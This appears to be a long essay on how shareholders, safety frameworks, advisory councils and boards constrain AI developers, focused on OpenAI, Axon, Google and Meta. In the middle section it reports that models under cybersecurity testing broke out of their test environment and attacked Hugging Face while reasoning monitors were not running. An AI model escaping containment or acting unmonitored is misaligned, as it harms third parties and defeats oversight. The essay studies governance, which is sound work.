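A credible threat to replace the board can also help, but not always. Suppose an activist investor can see the vote result and could win control of the board in a contest that costs 0.7. If the activist shares the other shareholders' interests and thinks the policy is good with probability *p*, they expect to gain *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 from it. The contest is worthwhile only if 2*p* − 1 is more than 0.7, which means *p* must be above 85%. The manager already used that standard, so the threat changes nothing in this case.

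But suppose the activist gets an extra 0.5 from the policy whether or not it is good for the company, perhaps because they care about safety for its own sake. They would now start a contest if *p* were above 60%. Three honest votes put *p* at 67%, so the manager gives in at three votes to avoid losing the board. The other shareholders also start to want the policy at three votes, so they have no reason to exaggerate. This illustrates the paper's result that an activist makes advisory votes more informative only if the activist's interests differ substantially from those of the other shareholders.

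Most shareholders vote against AI proposals, whereas the vote in the example is unanimous. The model also assumes that shareholders know something the manager doesn't. A developer's staff usually know more than its investors about what an AI system can do, so a vote on safety would mainly show how much risk investors will accept. A manager can learn this from the result but still needs a reason to care. The threat of an activist winning a contest for the board could be one, but at Meta and Alphabet no activist can win without the founders' votes.

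### Influence without a majority

Some filers get what they want without a vote. Bauer, Moers and Viehs (2015), in *Who Withdraws Shareholder Proposals and Does It Matter?*, studied more than 12,000 proposals at S&P 1500 companies from 1997 to 2009. Filers withdrew about a fifth of them. Influential investors were more likely to withdraw a proposal than private individuals, which suggests that companies prefer to bargain with shareholders who can cause them trouble. Withdrawals were less common where the chief executive owned more of the company. After filers withdrew proposals about executive pay, companies changed their pay practices.

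A vote that fails can also help a filer negotiate the following year. *An analysis of withdrawn shareholder proposals* found that unions often resubmitted a proposal that had won significant support and then withdrew it. The paper's explanation, inferred from the pattern of withdrawals, is that the company had settled. This may seem to conflict with the finding that companies carried out only four of 126 proposals with 30% to 50% support. Perhaps companies settle over smaller requests, such as a report, but resist proposals about takeover defences.

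Proposals about political spending are a useful comparison because, like most AI proposals, they ask a company to disclose something. Fisch and Robertson (2025) examined about 800 of them from 2015 to 2023. Filers withdrew between a quarter and a third, depending on the count. Average annual support ranged from roughly 23% to 38%, according to *Proxies for Politics* (2026), a summary of the same research. Companies tended to disclose more in later years even though most of the proposals had failed or never reached a vote. Other groups were pressing for disclosure too, so we can't credit the proposals with all of this improvement.

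*Investor activism, managerial responsiveness, and corporate social performance* (David, Bloom and Hillman, 2007) found that shareholder proposals made companies' social performance worse. The paper suggests that managers may have diverted resources from social performance to political efforts to resist the pressure and keep their discretion. Managers were more likely to settle with shareholders who had power, legitimacy and an urgent claim, but even these settlements didn't improve performance.

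David and colleagues inferred this diversion of resources rather than observing it. Activists may also choose companies that are already getting worse. Still, the result is compatible with the improvement in political disclosure, because publishing a list of donations takes far fewer resources than changing how a company operates. The risk for AI is that a developer with a small safety team might take people off testing to write the report that shareholders had asked for.

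### Political backlash and the case for advisory votes

*Why Shareholder-Driven Corporate Social Responsibility Failed* (Roe, 2026) argues that even successful pressure from shareholders may not last. In the 2010s, campaigners turned to fund managers such as BlackRock, which invest in almost every listed company. If one of these companies pollutes or does other damage, the investor loses money on some of its other holdings, so it has a reason to object. Campaigners hoped these investors would achieve what Congress had not.

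Roe thinks private pressure could take the place of a law if Congress had failed to pass one only because it was too dysfunctional. But if industries or voters had blocked the law, they could also turn against fund managers who pursued the same goal. Roe thinks this happened with climate change. Texas and other states threatened fund managers, sued them and withdrew pension money. BlackRock supported more than 45% of environmental and social proposals in 2020–21 but only 4% in 2023–24, while support among shareholders as a whole fell by half. In early 2026 Vanguard, another large fund manager, agreed to pay $29.5 million to settle a lawsuit by several states, and promised not to press companies to take particular steps to cut emissions.

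The timing of BlackRock's shifts supports Roe's argument, since it became an activist during Donald Trump's first term and retreated under Joe Biden, so a change of president doesn't explain its behaviour. The plan to repeal Rule 14a-8, announced four months after Roe's paper, also fits the argument. But BlackRock's retreat can't explain the whole decline in support for AI proposals, because BlackRock had already cut its support to 4% by the 2024 season, a year before votes for those proposals fell sharply.

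Roe accepts that campaigners might do better on issues that don't provoke a powerful opponent, or by building broader coalitions. AI developers are few and rich, and they could organise against safety proposals as oil companies did against climate measures. But the oil companies also had the support of drivers who didn't want to pay more for petrol, whereas most voters wouldn't notice the cost of a longer safety test.

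The SEC's case for repealing the rule includes an economic analysis that adds up the costs and benefits in dollars. The legal work that companies would avoid is easier to price than the reforms they would not make without the rule, so this kind of analysis can easily undervalue the rule.

Lewis and Foda, in *The SEC, Delaware and the High Stakes for Investors on Advisory Shareholder Proposals*, argue for keeping advisory votes. They work for the Shareholder Rights Group, which campaigns to protect shareholder proposals. They credit such proposals with helping to spread independent boards, regular votes on executive pay and sustainability reports. They also argue that advisory proposals win more votes than binding ones because investors can express a concern and still leave the decision to the board.

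There is independent evidence that shareholder proposals helped to spread yearly elections for all directors. Ertimur and colleagues cite research by Guo, Kruse and Nohel, who found that companies were more likely to make this change if they had received a proposal for it, after allowing for other known causes. Similar research found the same for removing "poison pills", a common takeover defence, and for counting employees' stock options as an expense. Shareholders had to persist, since proposals for yearly elections won a majority 61% of the time but boards acted on only 22% of those majorities within a year.

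### What carries over to AI safety

Yearly elections and the removal of poison pills spread partly because anyone could check whether a company had made the change, and partly because shareholders expected to profit from it. Anyone can also check whether a company has adopted an AI safety proposal if it asks for something specific, such as a rule that directors must see safety test results before every major release. A general request to take safety seriously would be easy to satisfy on paper.

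The second feature is harder to reproduce. Delaying a dangerous model would cost the developer's shareholders money, while most of the benefit would go to other people. Investors who own shares across the economy have more reason to accept that cost, because a catastrophe would damage the rest of their portfolios. But these investors are the large fund managers that have stopped supporting most social proposals.

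The process is also slow. A shareholder who files a proposal at Amazon in December will wait until May for a vote, and a board that loses may take a year or more to act. AI developers release new models every few months, so shareholders can use a proposal to seek a permanent rule about releases, but not to stop a particular model.

Companies seem to copy their competitors when responding to governance proposals or adopting social policies. This suggests that people who want a safety rule should start with Microsoft or Amazon, where no founder can outvote everyone else. If either adopted the rule, shareholders at Meta and Alphabet could point to a competitor that already followed it.

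## Why do managers often answer with symbolic concessions?

Companies don't always follow the safety rules they adopt. Managers under pressure can make a symbolic concession, which means they set up a committee, publish a report or make a pledge without changing the decision that people objected to. Sociologists call the resulting gap between an organisation's policy and its conduct "decoupling".

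### Where the idea comes from

John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave the classic explanation in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). Organisations depend on outsiders for money, staff and permission to operate, and those outsiders expect to see certain offices, plans and procedures. A school needs certified teachers and a standard curriculum to count as a school, whether or not these help pupils learn. But following every expected procedure can get in the way of daily work, so organisations adopt the procedures formally, let daily work depart from them, and avoid close inspection of their results. Staff and outsiders mostly assume in good faith that everyone is doing their job, so this can happen without anyone lying.

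Governments, customers and recruits now expect AI developers to publish a safety framework, so publishing one reveals little about how a company makes decisions.

In *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (1994), James Westphal and Edward Zajac looked for decoupling in executive pay at 570 of the largest US companies over almost two decades. Many adopted plans that tied the chief executive's pay to long-term results, then made little or no use of them. This was more common where the chief executive had more power over the board, and where the company had been doing badly. In *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (1998), they found that investors rewarded companies for announcing such plans even if the companies didn't carry them out, and that the announcements made more substantial reforms less likely.

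*Decoupling Policy from Practice* (2001) found a similar pattern in share buybacks. Buying back shares leaves managers less cash to spend on other things, but a company that announces a buyback usually doesn't have to complete it. Companies with powerful chief executives were again more likely to announce a programme and not follow through. So were companies that had done this before or had social ties to others that had, which suggests that managers learn from experience what they can get away with.

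Most buyback announcements did lead to real purchases, however. Clifford Stephens and Michael Weisbach, in *Actual Share Reacquisitions in Open-Market Repurchase Programs* (1998), found that companies bought an average of 74% to 82% of the promised shares within three years. None of this research was about safety, but the finding about powerful chief executives is a bad sign for companies like Meta, where the chief executive also holds most of the votes.

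Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell described another kind of decoupling in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), in which an organisation carries out a policy faithfully but the policy does little to achieve its purpose. They expected this to become more common as outsiders demanded more evidence of compliance, because an auditor can more easily check whether a company ran a test than whether the test was useful.

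OpenAI's monitoring of its own models had this problem to some extent. The company explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated on internal use of its best models and on its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. In July 2026, models undergoing cybersecurity tests broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitors for reading the models' reasoning did not run on those tests.

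### When a gesture is cheaper

Let *g* be the cost of a gesture, *R* the cost of the real change, *p* the chance that outsiders expose the gesture as empty, and *L* the loss to the company if they do. A manager who cares only about cost prefers the gesture when

*g* + *pL* < *R*.

Suppose employees and investors want three months of outside testing before each release. In this invented example, the delay would cost the company $50 million, while an advisory panel and a yearly report would cost $2 million. If there is a 20% chance that the panel and report are exposed as symbolic, and exposure would cost $100 million, their expected cost is 2 + 0.2 × 100 = $22 million. The manager chooses them because that is less than the cost of the delay.

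The real change becomes cheaper than the gesture once the chance of exposure passes 48% or the loss passes $240 million. Outside audits, required disclosures, legal protection for employees who speak up, and precise wording all raise the chance of exposure. Fines, lost staff and lost directorships raise the loss. Managers who expect to leave within two years have less to fear from the failure of a four-year promise.

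A manager's third option is to refuse openly. Suppose refusal would cost $30 million in bad press and resignations. At a 20% chance of exposure, the gesture is still the cheapest option. If auditors raise that chance to 60%, the gesture costs $62 million and the real change $50 million, so the manager refuses. Campaigners who make false promises more expensive may therefore get fewer promises, unless they also make refusal more expensive.

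### How to recognise a real concession

Five features make a concession hard to fake. The first is a budget with a stated amount and date, so that anyone can tell when the company falls short. The second is a named person with the authority to spend that budget or stop a release without asking the managers whose plans this would disrupt. The third is a trigger, a defined event after which the company must act. The fourth is someone outside the company who can verify what it did. The fifth is a penalty or obstacle for going back on the promise, such as a fine, a required public explanation or the need for somebody else's consent.

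A concession can be worth having without all five features. A small research grant needs no trigger, and a rule against a particular kind of release may need hardly any budget. But a promise with none of them depends entirely on the managers continuing to want it.

### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to look for ways to control AI systems smarter than humans. The company promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. The promised share may have been worth more than a billion dollars.

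*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team never received anything close to that share. Kahn spoke to about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. Its chips came out of the ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and senior managers routinely rejected the team's requests for extra capacity. The team did publish some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

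According to later *New Yorker* reporting, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, four people who had worked on or closely with the team said it got between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. One researcher said most of that was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. Researchers thought OpenAI was keeping the better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes.

The wording of the pledge makes it hard to say when OpenAI broke it. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. On the last reading, a team with 1% or 2% was on schedule, but a pledge that can't be broken for three years is of little use to a research team. The percentages may also not be comparable, because the pledge covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the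 company's total was probably growing.

The team depended heavily on one of its two leaders, the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. He voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and did not return to work after Altman was reinstated. Most of Kahn's sources said the shortages then got worse because nobody else on the team had enough influence to argue for its share, although one said the shortages had existed from the start. In May 2024 Sutskever and the other leader, Jan Leike, resigned. OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Goldman and Kahn (2024) relayed a report that the team's work would become part of the company's wider research.

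The pledge included something like a budget, but no agreed way to calculate it. The team's leaders had no authority over the chips. Nothing required OpenAI to make up a shortfall, no outsider could check the allocation, and the company could disband the team without anyone's consent. The public found out mainly because people left and others talked to reporters anonymously.

It is unclear whether OpenAI meant the commitment when it made it. According to the *New Yorker*, when Leike complained, the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, replied that the commitment had never been realistic. Leike also called the team "a pretty effective retention tool". If so, the promise benefited the company by helping it keep researchers who might otherwise have left. But these accounts come largely from people who were disappointed, and the managers may have made the promise sincerely and changed their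 minds when chips became more valuable for products. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike's resignation by emphasising rigorous tests of models under development, which suggests they also disagreed with him about what safety work the company needed.

### OpenAI's two safety frameworks

OpenAI has two public documents about severe risks from its models. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own rules. It defines "High" and "Critical" levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each requires. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) is for regulators. It serves as the safety framework required by California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and as the public summary of a framework under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

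Not For Private Gain calls the newer document a watered-down version of the older one. It argues that the difference casts serious doubt on OpenAI's commitment to anything found only in the older document, because the California penalties apply to breaches of the newer one.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches the highest level of risk | OpenAI halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards | OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level |
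| Models used only inside the company | Covers major internal agents, and Critical models during development | Covers them "in some cases", for risks from evading oversight |
| Outside testing | OpenAI will arrange it if it thinks a release warrants it and good testing is available | OpenAI "may solicit" it |
| Types of risk | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | Also nuclear and radiological, harmful manipulation, and wider loss of control |
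| Harm it aims to prevent | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Changes | Review at least once a year | Review at least once a year; material changes and reasons published within 30 days |

The first two rows support the criticism. A company can cause harm with a model it never releases, as the Hugging Face incident showed, and the clearest duty to stop developing such a model appears only in the document with less legal force. The criticism about outside testing is weaker, because both frameworks let OpenAI decide whether to seek it. Not For Private Gain also criticizes the newer document for giving less responsibility to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that assesses risks and safeguards. But OpenAI's leaders appoint that group, may reject its recommendations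 and can decide without it, so it was never much of a check on them. The newer framework is also broader in some ways, covering more types of risk and much smaller disasters.

When OpenAI (2026) published the newer framework, it said that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. The new document, according to OpenAI, applies the relevant parts to particular legal duties. This is a reasonable way to organise two sets of rules, but it also means that OpenAI can decide which of its promises a regulator can enforce.

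The Preparedness Framework soon faced a test. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model in development, might have Critical cyber capability, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the designation on 1 September. The company paused many Astra workloads. Around the same time it stopped one type of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, at what it described as great cost. Unlike the compute pledge, the framework set a threshold for action, and the company made a sacrifice when a model reached it.

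OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face incident, so we can't tell how much it would have done because of the framework alone. It had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it hadn't. Not For Private Gain objects that the company was improvising safeguards when it should have been applying standards written in advance. The largest run restarted on 28 August. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices.

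### The managers' case

Managers have legitimate reasons to avoid firm commitments. One is that nobody knows which precautions the next model will need. In 2023, it seemed sensible to ask for a fixed share of compute for alignment research. By August 2026, OpenAI was using a good deal of compute for a different precaution, monitoring its own models, which added roughly 20% to the inference compute (the computing used to run a model) of the monitored work. A company with a rigid research budget might have found it harder to spare compute for monitoring.

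Some demands are also impossible to meet as written. Suppose campaigners ask a developer to prove that a model is safe before releasing it. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they can't rule out that someone will find one later, and OpenAI treats its own results as a lower limit on what a model might do. A manager can only refuse this demand or offer something that resembles it. The manager could agree to a request that names a test and a result that would stop the release.

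Competition is another reason. A developer that delays a model bears the losses alone, while its rivals may release something just as dangerous. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), in late 2026 OpenAI cited its own pause as an example of a decision it had to make without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. It proposed common standards so that more careful companies would not fall behind. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already lets it relax safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

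This argument is strongest if the company supports a rule that would also bind its rivals. OpenAI's record of supporting such rules is mixed. The *New Yorker* reported that Altman had publicly called for regulation while the company quietly lobbied against it, including against bills that largely matched his own proposals. The standards OpenAI proposed in 2026 leave open who would enforce them.

None of these arguments justifies a misleading promise. A manager who needs flexibility can commit to a budget for one year, or reserve the right to change course and explain why.

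### How gestures come to bind

A policy adopted for show can take real effect if the people hired to run it believe in it. András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) examines a government agency in a post-communist country that had adopted a new budgeting method for show. To keep up appearances, the agency hired people trained in the method. They believed in it, and as they gained influence, the agency began to use it in earnest. OpenAI's Superalignment team also took the company's promise seriously, but it lost its main protector within months and lasted less than a year.

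Legislators can also turn a voluntary practice into a duty. AI developers began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily in 2023. SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to write, publish and comply with one. They must describe how they assess catastrophic risks, decide whether safeguards are adequate, use outside evaluators and handle risks from models used internally. They must also review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish their reasons for it. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework.

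California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This is small next to the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March 2026, so the fine itself hardly affects the manager's inequality. An official finding that a company broke its own safety rules could hurt it far more, through lost customers, staff and political support. The law also makes exposure more likely, because it gives outsiders a text to compare with the company's conduct. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released its model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this.

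SB 53 leaves developers to write most of the promises it enforces. The manager's inequality predicts that developers will respond by promising less. The narrower parts of OpenAI's second framework fit that prediction but don't prove it, since a company might leave internal rules out of a legal document simply because the law doesn't require them. The law's ban on misleading statements may also cover claims OpenAI makes elsewhere, including in the Preparedness Framework.

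OpenAI now wants Congress to adopt the same approach. *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes a national framework based on what state safety laws have in common. The Institute for Security and Technology called this "reverse federalism", which would write SB 53 and similar laws from New York and Illinois into federal law. A federal version would also hold OpenAI's rivals to their published promises. But it would give developers a reason to promise more only if Congress also set minimum contents for their safety frameworks, such as the point at which a developer must stop training a model.

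## What can an advisory council achieve?

An advisory council is a group of outside experts whose advice a company asks for and may ignore. Its members usually have full-time jobs elsewhere and see only what the company shows them. Companies set up councils partly to learn about risks their own staff don't understand well and partly to reassure critics, so a company can easily set one up just for show.

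Most councils have only the right to be heard. OpenAI's council on mental health is one of them, and reporters have described in unusual detail what happened when all its members disagreed with the company.

### OpenAI's council and the erotic mode

During 2025 OpenAI began consulting psychologists and other experts, including about parental controls for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published in September, said the experts would advise on product, research and policy decisions, but "OpenAI remains accountable for the choices we make". The company thereby accepted responsibility and reserved the right to overrule its advisers.

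On 14 October OpenAI formally announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. The company chose the eight members, and Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists researchers from Harvard, Stanford and Oxford among them. In its announcement, *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), OpenAI promised regular check-ins and recurring meetings but did not promise to publish the council's advice or reply to it. Before the announcement, individual members had influenced which parental controls OpenAI built first and how it worded alerts to parents of a teenager in distress. This advice was easy to take because OpenAI had already decided to build the controls.

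Hours after introducing the council, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December. He had not warned his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. OpenAI had banned erotic content since late 2021, after a text game built on its models sometimes steered players into scenes of sexual violence they hadn't asked for. Altman told critics that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Fortune, 2025) and compared the feature to age-restricted films.

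OpenAI told the council it was going ahead with X-rated talk in ChatGPT despite members' strong reservations. When they met company representatives in January 2026, the members were furious and unanimous in their objections, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that children would find ways to access the feature. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder calls this a vote against the feature, but the Journal described only a shared objection.

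By then, OpenAI had moved the launch from December to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the feature again to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. The Journal published its account of the January meeting later that month. On 26 March OpenAI confirmed that it had put the feature on hold indefinitely. The feature still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

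### Why OpenAI shelved the feature

It would be easy to credit the council, since it objected and the company eventually stopped. But OpenAI had several other reasons to stop.

OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages at one point mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. About 100 million people under 18 use ChatGPT each week, so at that rate the system would treat 12 million of them as adults, though not all would seek erotica. OpenAI replied that its system performed about as well as others in the industry and that none would ever be foolproof. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), training the models on sexual material also led them to produce illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out.

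Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with a "relatively small upside". They were disputing the main commercial argument for it, Altman's suggestion that it would increase growth and revenue. Some employees doubted that erotica had anything to do with the company's mission. Heise's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*, citing the Financial Times, reported that criticism from investors and resistance inside the company were decisive.

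OpenAI also faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and in the week it shelved the erotic mode, it told investors that the lawsuits were among the top risks to its business. That same week, it closed its video app, Sora, and lost a planned $1 billion investment from Disney. It wanted to concentrate on tools for work, including a "super app" built around ChatGPT. OpenAI was cutting side projects so quickly that it might have dropped the erotic mode even if the council had approved.

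The council's advice was clearly not enough by itself, because OpenAI heard it in January and carried on. But OpenAI's official reason for stopping is closer to the council's objection than to anyone else's. Inquirer's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reported that the company said it wanted long-term research on the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachments before making a decision. If the age check had been the only problem, OpenAI could have waited for a better one without researching how adults become attached to a chatbot. The council's argument may have persuaded managers after all, or they may have chosen the most respectable of several reasons.

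Most likely, the council weakened a project that investors and a change of strategy might have ended anyway. Its warning became public less than a month before OpenAI shelved the project, and investors worried about the company's reputation could then read that OpenAI's own experts agreed with them. Only internal records could show how much this mattered.

By June 2026 the company's page listed six council members instead of eight, without explaining the change. Sara Johansen of Stanford was no longer listed. In August OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) quoted a Dr. Sara Johansen as the company's head of mental health and well-being product policy. If this is the same person, as seems likely, she now has more say over products but is no longer independent of the company.

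### Google, Axon and Meta

In spring 2019, Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to advise it on AI ethics. Employees petitioned against the appointment of Kay Coles James, the president of a right-wing think tank, and critics also objected to the appointment of a drone company's chief executive. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, publicly resigned. Google dissolved the council about a week after announcing it, before it had time to give advice, so the council changed nothing about Google's products.

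Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board that lasted much longer. The board could only advise, but it published reports, and its operating principles required the company to consult it. In 2019 it concluded that facial recognition was not reliable enough for body cameras. According to Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025), Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, agreed that the technology raised serious ethical concerns. The company left it out of its cameras. The board also persuaded Axon to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media.

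The board then spent more than a year examining a plan to put Tasers on drones. In spring 2022 it voted 8–4 against even a small trial, in which police would use the drone only where they might otherwise fire a gun. It also specified what controls Axon would need if it went ahead anyway. A few weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Smith announced a far larger plan to install Taser drones in schools and other public places, linked to constant camera surveillance. The board's chair, Barry Friedman, told The Markup (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023) that he had begged Smith to consult the board first.

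Four days after the announcement, nine of the twelve members resigned. Their joint letter, Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), said that they had accepted being "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before, but that the company had now broken its commitment to consult them. MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reported the halt and the resignations together. According to Government Fleet, Smith said Axon was pausing the programme and called the school drone "an idea, not a product". The plan had also caused a public outcry, so the resignations may not have been the only reason for the pause.

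Axon did not give up the idea. In April 2023 it said it still saw opportunities for robots with "less-lethal" weapons, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker. It had also replaced the ethics board with a new council led by one of its executive vice presidents. The Markup found no public reports from the new council, and the old board's reports were no longer on Axon's website.

The decision on facial recognition lasted about six years. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compare faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. Smith argued that the technology had become much more accurate and that the test was early field research. Friedman wanted Axon to publish the evidence for that improvement, according to an Associated Press report carried by Sentinel Colorado. It is reasonable to change a decision when the facts change, but the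 board that had set the original standard was no longer there to judge whether Axon had met it.

Meta's Oversight Board has more power than the other three. Its decisions on whether a particular post or account stays on Facebook or Instagram are binding, but its recommendations about Meta's general rules are advisory. In 2021 it upheld the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts after the attack on the US Capitol, but objected that Meta had set no end date. Meta then set the suspension at two years. Critics say the board avoids controversial decisions and measures its own success poorly.

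Each of the Oversight Board's binding decisions about a single post costs Meta very little, so the Board's example doesn't show that an AI developer would accept the same arrangement for model releases, where one decision could cost it billions of dollars.

### How to design a council

A company that wants a useful council has to decide the council's responsibilities, legal form, membership, decision rules and resources. The four councils differ on most of these.

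| Council | Who chose the first members | Is its advice public? | Must the company follow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's well-being council | OpenAI | No commitment to publish | No |
| Google's 2019 council | Google | It gave none | No |
| Axon's ethics board | Axon | Yes, in reports | No, but Axon had promised to consult it |
| Meta's Oversight Board | A selection committee set up by Meta | Yes | On individual posts and accounts only |

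A council can interpret a company's ethical principles, review each release, or even elect directors, as Anthropic's trust does. Google DeepMind's internal council recommends whether to continue developing or deploying a model. Reviewing releases gives a council a definite moment to intervene, but it would miss harm from a model the company is still testing.

A council's legal form affects its independence and its access to information. Employees on an internal council know whom to ask and can pick up information informally, but managers can dismiss them or close the council. Outsiders can speak more freely, but they learn less. A contract can oblige the company to follow an external council's decisions, but if the company breaks it, a court will usually award damages instead of ordering the company to comply. Rights written into the company's charter or attached to a special class of shares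 are easier to enforce.

A council can fail because of who its first members are, as Google's did. Once those members are appointed, a council is more independent if its members choose their own successors, serve fixed terms and can lose their seats only for misconduct. Existing councils have between five and 22 members. A larger council can cover more subjects, but its members find it harder to agree. In a small one, a single conflict of interest matters more.

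Voting and meeting rules can make a council useless in an emergency. If it needs a large majority or a high quorum, it may fail to reach a decision. If only the company can call a meeting, the company can avoid hearing an objection. Axon's board met officially twice a year, with informal contact in between. Smith announced the school drones less than ten days after the Uvalde shooting.

Members also need time, money and information. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting, or $15,000 for someone who attended both official meetings. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, did research and drafted reports for Axon's board. Members of Meta's board reportedly receive six-figure salaries for part-time work. Meta funds the board several years in advance through a trust, which makes it harder for the company to punish an unwelcome decision by cutting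 the budget. A council does best to combine what managers tell it with other sources, such as internal auditors and ordinary employees, because managers may leave out bad news or bury it in a long document.

### When advice without power works

OpenAI's council gave its warning in a private meeting, and the public learned of it from anonymous sources. Leaks are a poor way to publish advice because the leaker chooses what to reveal, and the company may respond by telling its advisers less. Members avoid both problems if they agree at the start that they may publish their advice. Axon's board had begun writing a public report on the drone trial when Smith made his announcement, so the company could not have ignored the 8–4 vote quietly for long.

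A joint threat to resign can influence a company that still values its advisers' reputations, but it is hard to use twice. The nine who left Axon helped to stop the drones for a while, but they lost their access to the company's plans. By the time they published a critical report in January 2023, a council led by an Axon executive had replaced them. Members therefore have good reason to tolerate some rejected advice and save the threat for a more important decision, as Axon's advisory board did for years.

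Advice can also reach people with power that the advisers lack. The Jubitz Family Foundation, an Axon shareholder, proposed that the company stop developing Taser drones, citing its failure to consult the board. Axon opposed the proposal, estimating that police could have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of fatal shootings. It did not explain the calculation when The Markup asked.

Courts may be another such ally. In October 2026 eight US states sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that it had designed ChatGPT to encourage emotional dependence, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. The council had warned that the erotic mode carried the same danger. If OpenAI had launched that mode and users had come to harm, the users' lawyers could have argued that the company knew the risk. Advisers who want managers to take that possibility seriously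 should put their objections in writing.

An advisory council without power works best when it can take its concerns directly to someone who has it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can hold back a release on safety grounds, though it might not consider erotica part of its job. If the well-being council had been able to take its objections to the committee in January, people who could stop the launch would have heard them.

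## What power do OpenAI's nonprofit board and safety committee have?

OpenAI's nonprofit has dismissed the company's chief executive only once, when it removed Sam Altman in November 2023. It agreed to take him back four days later. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, can also hold back a single model through its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which is a narrower power but easier to use.

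### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023 the nonprofit had six directors. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board".

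The board had the legal right to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive because the nonprofit controlled the for-profit subsidiary, and a majority of the nonprofit's directors could replace the chief executive without giving investors a reason. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, but it had no seat on the board and learned of the dismissal minutes before the public did. OpenAI had warned investors that the mission came before their returns and that they should think of their money as something like a donation.

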